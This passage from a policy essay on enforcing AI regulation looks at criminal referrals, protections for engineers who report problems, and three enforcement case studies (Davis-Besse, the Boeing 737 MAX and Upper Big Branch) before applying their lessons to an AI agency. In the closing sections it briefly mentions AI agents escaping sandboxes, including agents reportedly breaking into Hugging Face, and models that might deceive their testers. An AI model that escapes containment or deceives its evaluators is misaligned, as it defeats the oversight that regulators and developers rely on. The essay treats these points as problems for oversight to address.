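Lower courts have enforced that warning. In 2005 a federal judge in Alabama threw out testimony that Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, had given to the SEC, because prosecutors had secretly influenced where the SEC questioned him and what it asked. An AI agency should warn every witness in writing that prosecutors may see the answers, and it should never let prosecutors plan its interviews.

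Evidence moves much less freely from prosecutors to the agency, because grand jury secrecy generally prevents prosecutors from sharing what a grand jury has heard. In *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), the Supreme Court held that even the Justice Department's civil lawyers need a court order to see grand jury material, and must show a particular need for it. If an engineer told a grand jury about a dangerous flaw in a model, the safety agency might not find out for months. The engineer could tell the agency too, but a defense lawyer would probably advise against it. The agency should therefore collect the technical evidence it needs before it refers a case, unless waiting would give someone time to destroy records.

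A referral can also cut off the agency's best source of information, the company's employees. They have a right against self-incrimination, though the company doesn't, and many will stop talking once they hear about a grand jury. In a civil case, the jury can hold that silence against them. Judges sometimes pause the civil case so that employees don't have to choose between hurting their defense there and giving testimony that prosecutors could use. If the case was about fixing a dangerous system, a pause could delay the fix. Congress could require that any such pause leave safety orders in force.

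### Would the threat of prison silence engineers?

An AI agency needs engineers to report mistakes quickly, but they may hesitate if a report could become evidence against them. The case of RaDonda Vaught, a Tennessee nurse, shows why. In 2017 she gave a patient the wrong drug, and the patient died. She reported the error promptly, but a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and she received three years of probation. Nursing organizations warned that nurses would hide their mistakes. It is hard to know how many did, because hidden mistakes are not counted.

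A very large company can treat a fine as a business expense, but an executive has to serve a prison sentence personally. Even a short sentence might get executives' attention. In April 2025 the president of J.H. Baxter, a group of wood treatment companies in Oregon, was sentenced to 90 days in prison. According to the EPA, he had known that the business was illegally evaporating hazardous wastewater and had lied to state regulators about it. The companies' criminal fine was only $1.5 million.

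The two arguments are largely about different crimes. Vaught's offense was carelessness, and her honesty helped convict her, whereas Baxter's president lied. If engineers can be prosecuted for careless mistakes, they have a reason to keep quiet about them. Prosecuting them for hiding mistakes instead gives them a reason to speak up. Congress can avoid most of the conflict by limiting AI crimes to lying, destroying evidence and knowingly defying an order.

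Some of the fear would remain, because an engineer who reports an escape can't be sure how a prosecutor will later describe it. The FRONTIER Act makes this worse because it lets the attorney general request the auditor's materials, which might include notes of interviews with engineers. The bill doesn't restrict the use of these materials in a criminal case, and prosecutors wouldn't need a grand jury subpoena to get them. A good lawyer might therefore advise an engineer to say very little to the auditor.

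Aviation has a well-tested alternative. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA normally won't penalize a pilot for an inadvertent violation if the pilot filed a report within 10 days, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. This works partly because NASA can't punish anyone, so CAISI might be a better place to send AI safety reports than the office that enforces the rules.

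Congress could also bar prosecutors from using an engineer's truthful report, or truthful answers to an auditor, against that engineer. Prosecutors could still use them against the company and the executives who made the decisions. The protection should not cover false statements, and prosecutors should still be able to charge the engineer for the underlying conduct if they can prove it with other evidence. A broader immunity would let a guilty manager avoid prosecution by being the first to report the violation.

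## What happened when existing regulators used these powers?

In each of three well-documented cases, a company faced inspections, fines and criminal charges. The cases involved a nuclear plant in Ohio, Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and a coal mine in West Virginia. Federal staff were already checking each company's work, and each company hid something important from them.

### The Davis-Besse reactor

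In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was never meant to hold the pressure, kept the water in. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

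The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had two resident inspectors at the plant, and the warning signs went back years. In 1998 the reactor's unexplained water loss rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the loss stayed at more than twice its old level. Inspectors did not pursue it because the legal limit was one gallon a minute. Boric acid clogged the plant's radiation monitors hundreds of times, and workers had to clean the air coolers 28 times in less than three years. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-colored deposits on the reactor's lid. The inspector didn't remember them but told GAO he wouldn't have thought them significant.

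GAO blamed a lack of knowledge more than a lack of access. The resident inspectors didn't know what the deposits could mean, and a regional inspector who oversaw work on the lid in 2000 didn't know about the NRC's warnings about boric acid. Vacancies made this worse, because the regional office had no senior engineer for Davis-Besse for most of the year from June 1997 and for about eight months from September 1999. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which meant fewer inspections.

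The NRC had a chance to find the hole sooner. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up in similar tubes at another plant, it asked operators to inspect theirs by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until February 16. GAO found that the staff had no guidance for deciding when to shut down a reactor. Their risk estimate was too low, but still exceeded the level the agency normally accepted.

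The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was largely meant to save FirstEnergy money. The five commissioners called most of the inspector general's findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" in a letter released by the NRC (2003). They pointed out that the staff had predicted the cracks in the tubes fairly accurately and had not known about the hole. That is a reasonable defense of the staff's judgment on the cracks, but the agency had years of clues about the corrosion.

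FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. It sent five letters arguing that its earlier inspections made it safe to wait, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The company later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. If the NRC had known about the leak, it would have shut down the plant immediately, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005).

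That notice proposed a fine of $5.45 million. The NRC could have sought about $75 million for the largest violation alone, but it chose $5 million, partly because the company had already lost so much money while the plant was closed. The two-year shutdown and repairs cost about $640 million. FirstEnergy reported almost $12 billion in revenue for 2005, so the whole fine equaled about four hours of revenue.

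The NRC's investigators and one of its reactor inspectors built a criminal case and referred it to the Justice Department. In January 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary accepted a deferred prosecution agreement and agreed to pay $28 million, none of which it could legally recover from customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The Justice Department said the financial penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by delaying the inspection. By Becker's rule, a penalty of that size is too small to deter.

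Juries convicted two employees, David Geisen in 2007 and Andrew Siemaszko in 2008, and acquitted a contractor. Geisen received four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Siemaszko received probation and a fine.

The NRC also banned both men from nuclear work for five years. Its hearing board later set aside Geisen's ban because the agency had not shown that he knew his statements were false, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). This was odd because the jury had convicted him under a much stricter standard of proof.

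### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check aircraft designs on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all. Boeing has had a formal organization for this work since 2009. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that about 45 FAA employees oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who held delegated powers. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

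Delegates worked for the company whose designs they were checking. A House committee found in 2020 that 39% of respondents to a 2016 Boeing survey said they had experienced undue pressure.

The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command. In 2016 Boeing expanded it to work at low speeds and move part of the tail about four times as far. Boeing employees told some FAA engineers about the change, but two Boeing pilots concealed it from the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need. The group let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

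In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

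The FAA does not appear to have fined Boeing for concealing the change to MCAS. In 2021 the company agreed to pay the agency at least $17 million, about two and a half hours of its revenue, over other violations, mainly unapproved parts on hundreds of 737s. In 2022 Boeing paid the SEC $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

The FBI and the Transportation Department's inspector general handled the criminal investigation, and there is no public record of an FAA referral. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, about a day and a half of Boeing's revenue. The agreement did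 not require an independent monitor.

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot. A jury acquitted him in 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal in December, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

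The Trump administration chose not to take the case to trial. Fortune (2025) reported that under a new agreement in May 2025, the department dropped the charge and Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, including $445 million for the families. The agreement also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, according to the Associated Press (2025).

Judge Reed O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for air safety but dismissed the case that November, FlightGlobal reported. The families appealed and lost. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it had no jurisdiction to decide whether the dismissal served the public interest, and it refused to reconsider in May 2026 (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). In 2020 the department had wrongly told a families' representative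 that Boeing was not under criminal investigation.

The families' civil lawsuits have also been slow. In August 2026, more than seven years after the Ethiopian crash, a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of one passenger, according to AFP's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026).

### The Upper Big Branch mine

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration concluded that worn cutting equipment had ignited a small pocket of methane. The fire then spread through coal dust, which the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, should have cleaned up or covered with crushed limestone.

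The agency already knew that the mine was dangerous. In 2009 its inspectors issued 515 citations and orders there, and 48 of the orders made miners leave part of the mine. The agency proposed about $900,000 in fines that year, an amount Massey earned in roughly three hours.

Massey could also delay paying by contesting the fines. After Congress raised mine penalties in 2006, operators across the country began contesting about a quarter of all violations, up from less than a tenth. By early 2010 the commission that hears these disputes had a backlog of about 16,000 cases.

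The delays weakened a more serious penalty. Since 1977, the agency had been able to declare that a mine had a "pattern of violations." For each new serious violation after that, it would order the affected area closed until the operator fixed the violation. But the agency counted only violations that were no longer under dispute, so operators could avoid the declaration by contesting them. The agency had never successfully used this power before the explosion. In 2009, a computer error also left Upper Big Branch off a list of mines due for a warning.

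An internal review found that many inspectors were inexperienced and had overlooked the extent of the coal dust. Mine staff also hindered them by warning people underground when inspectors arrived and by leaving known hazards out of the official safety records. In 2012 a panel from the government's occupational safety research institute concluded that proper enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it.

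In December 2011 the agency fined the operator $10.8 million, about 0.4% of Massey's annual revenue. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey by then, paid the fine as part of a $209 million settlement in which the Justice Department promised not to prosecute the company. The settlement included $46.5 million for two injured miners and the families of the dead, $80 million for safety improvements and $48 million for research.

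The agreement did not protect individuals, so prosecutors started with lower-ranking employees and worked upward. Four of them went to prison. The mine's superintendent admitted to warning of inspections and having a methane detector disabled. The security chief lied to investigators and tried to destroy records.

Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, went on trial in 2015. Prosecutors argued that he had considered it cheaper to pay fines than to obey the rules. The jury convicted him of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards, but acquitted him of felony charges of lying to investors and regulators. The conviction was only a misdemeanor under mining law, so the maximum sentence was a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, which the judge imposed. Three of the lower-ranking employees had received longer sentences.

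### Staff, penalties and delay

| | Davis-Besse | Boeing 737 MAX | Upper Big Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators knew beforehand | Leaks, rust and acid deposits from 1998 | Some FAA engineers knew in 2016 that MCAS had changed; the training group did not | Hundreds of violations in 2009 |
| Staffing and expertise | Two resident inspectors who didn't recognize the signs; regional vacancies | About 45 FAA staff overseeing 1,500 Boeing delegates | Frequent inspections, often by inexperienced staff |
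| Civil penalty, as a share of the company's annual revenue | $5.45 million (0.05%) | $17 million to the FAA for other violations (0.03%) | $10.8 million (0.4%) |
| Who referred the criminal case | NRC investigators and an inspector | No public FAA referral; FBI and an inspector general investigated | No public agency referral; FBI and an inspector general investigated |
| Main charges | False statements and concealment | Conspiracy to defraud the government | Conspiracy, false statements and obstruction |
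| Outcome for the company | $28 million deferred prosecution agreement | Deferred prosecution, breach, then dismissal | $209 million non-prosecution agreement |
| Outcome for individuals | Two convicted, one acquitted; no prison | One acquitted | Five imprisoned, including the chief executive |
| Time to result | 4 years from the false statements to the agreement; 7 to the last conviction | 4 years from the concealment to the first agreement; 9 to the dismissal | 20 months from the explosion to the settlement; almost 6 years to the chief executive's conviction |

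A lack of expertise was the main government failure at Davis-Besse. The vacancies reduced inspection hours, but another inspector with the same training might have missed the same rust. The FAA had too few people and depended on Boeing's employees, who could lose favor with their employer for reporting problems. Its staff shortage explains why it delegated so much, but more staff would not necessarily have uncovered a deliberate lie.

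Weak penalties mattered most at the Upper Big Branch mine. Inspectors found hundreds of violations, but the fines were small and the company could postpone paying them. Raising the fines in 2006 had made enforcement slower, because companies disputed more of them and Congress didn't provide enough judges to hear the cases. An AI agency would face a similar problem on a smaller scale, since each of the largest developers can afford to contest everything.

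At Davis-Besse, the shutdown cost more than 100 times as much as the civil fine. This suggests that closing a facility until the operator proves it has fixed the problem can be a much stronger penalty than a fine. But the NRC used that power only after workers had found the hole, and the threat of a shutdown may have given FirstEnergy a reason to lie.

Prosecutors became involved only after the three original failures, so slow prosecution didn't cause them. It may have mattered more in Boeing's case after 2021. The government took more than three years to declare the company's compliance program inadequate, and an independent monitor might have noticed sooner. Blankenship was indicted only about five months before the usual five-year deadline for charges. An AI developer could replace a model several times in that time, although the people responsible might still work there.

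The NRC had its own investigators, but its case wasn't much faster than the one against Boeing. FirstEnergy and Boeing both reached their agreements about four years after the deception. But the NRC's investigators could build a case when nobody had died. Without them, the FBI probably wouldn't have spent years investigating a corroded reactor lid.

### What changed afterward

An NRC task force made 51 recommendations after Davis-Besse, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency required closer inspections of reactor lids, taught inspectors about boric acid, and set a target of keeping resident inspectors' posts filled at least 90% of the time. It rejected GAO's advice to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions.

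In 2010 one of the new lid inspections found flaws in 24 tubes on Davis-Besse's replacement lid before the acid had weakened the steel. The NRC acknowledged that without this inspection the plant could have ended up in a situation like that of 2002. This is direct evidence that the reform worked against the problem it targeted, although it comes from a single inspection at one plant.

Congress changed the FAA's delegation system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must also disclose more about safety-critical systems. Nobody has measured how much these changes have improved aircraft design. The 2024 blowout is a poor test of the law, which was mainly about design, because workers had left out the bolts that held the panel in place. Boeing then failed 33 of 89 checks in an FAA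 audit of its 737 production, so its problems went well beyond MCAS.

The mine safety agency began surprise inspections of high-risk mines within weeks of the explosion. That November, the Labor Department used another neglected power from 1977 for the first time, asking a judge to close a Massey mine in Kentucky that it considered persistently dangerous. Massey decided to shut the mine permanently. In 2013 the agency changed its rules so that contested violations would count toward a pattern.

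Coal mining deaths fell from 18 in 2009, the year before the explosion, to 8 in 2016. The number of miners also fell by about 40%, so the death rate fell by only about a quarter. With so few deaths, chance could explain part of that drop.

The evidence is better for a smaller reform. Later in 2010 Congress required publicly traded companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the agency already published those records online. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared the mines covered by the requirement with other mines. They found that it reduced citations by 11% and injuries by 13%, and slightly lowered productivity. An AI agency could require the same of developers once they are publicly traded, but it would need to define incidents carefully so that companies don't look more dangerous just because they report more honestly.

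### How well does the comparison with AI hold up?

Nuclear, aviation and mining inspectors enforce standards that engineers have developed over decades. Mining engineers have known for about a century that crushed limestone can stop a coal dust explosion. The nuclear industry knew about boric acid corrosion long before 2002, and the NRC had a numerical limit for leaks. Nobody has a comparable number for how much unexpected behavior an AI model can safely show.

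The difference affects some powers more than others. A fine for exceeding a technical limit requires a limit that experts accept. Blankenship's conviction also depended on established safety standards, and prosecutors would struggle to bring a similar case against an AI executive while experts still disagree about which precautions work. Even at Davis-Besse, GAO's consultants thought the NRC's risk estimate was probably so uncertain that its value was questionable. An official deciding whether an AI model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe would have much less evidence.

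An AI agency would also find it harder to approve a restart. The NRC gave FirstEnergy a checklist that included replacing the reactor lid, fixing its safety programs and showing that its staff were ready. An AI agency could write a good checklist for fixing a leaky sandbox, but not for a model that might be deceiving its testers, because nobody has a reliable test for such deception yet.

The comparison is also limited because AI models change faster than reactors. The corrosion at Davis-Besse developed over at least four years, which gave inspectors many chances to notice it. A frontier developer may train, test and release a model in less time than the NRC needed to negotiate one shutdown date, so an inspection schedule that works for a reactor could miss most of a model's life.

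A regulator can enforce rules against lying before the science is mature. FirstEnergy misreported which parts of the lid its workers had inspected, and Massey's staff left known hazards out of official records. An AI agency can require a developer to report accurately which tests it ran, what it found and when, even if experts disagree about what the results mean. The agency can also check those reports against internal messages and logs.

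The lesson about expertise also applies to AI, although it is harder to put into practice. Davis-Besse's inspectors needed to pass odd signs to someone who could interpret them, and the NRC had specialists who might have done so. With AI, even the specialists may not recognize the problem, so it is more important to record and share unexplained events, such as the irregular activity OpenAI detected two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An agency that collects reports only of events above a fixed threshold could repeat the NRC's mistake with the one-gallon limit.

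Boeing's experience shows a risk in any system that relies on people the developer pays. The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors would be more independent than Boeing's delegates, but they would still depend on the developer for their next contract. A tiny government office might not know enough to question their work.

All three of these industries had serious failures despite good standards, so better AI science wouldn't be enough on its own to make regulation work. An agency can check records, fill vacancies and resolve disputes quickly while the science improves.

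### What routine enforcement shows

Two disasters and a near miss are a poor sample for judging regulators, because people study these cases when something has gone badly wrong. Governments rarely hold an inquiry when an inspector prevents an accident, so the cases can show how enforcement fails but not how often it fails.

Aviation's longer record is more encouraging. From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person. Manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work throughout that period, so delegation can coexist with excellent safety, though this doesn't prove that delegation caused it. Airlines also had better pilot training, warning systems and incident reporting, and the record excludes both MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

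Severe penalties are rare in nuclear enforcement. When GAO wrote its report in 2004, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in 28 years, after finding control room staff asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In fiscal 2003 it proposed a total of $120,000 in fines against power plant operators, for two cases of incomplete or inaccurate information. Such low numbers could mean that plants were following the rules, or that the agency was too lenient. Davis-Besse had received only the best ratings under the NRC's new system until workers found the hole in its reactor vessel head.

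Mining is a better test because the government must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year. The economists Thomas Kniesner and John Leeth (2004) tried more than 200 ways of estimating how enforcement affected injuries in underground coal mines. Even the estimate most favorable to the agency suggested that its enforcement cost more than it was worth. They studied an earlier period with lower fines, and a model of ordinary injuries may miss much of the benefit of preventing a rare explosion. Still, their result suggests that more inspections don't always make an industry safer.

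An AI agency would have the opposite problem, because a catastrophe could do enormous damage but there are almost no ordinary injuries to count. It could instead track how quickly developers detect escapes, how often the same fault returns, and how many incidents their reports leave out. The agency could use these figures to judge whether enforcement was changing anything before a catastrophe happened, though they would not directly measure the chance of one.
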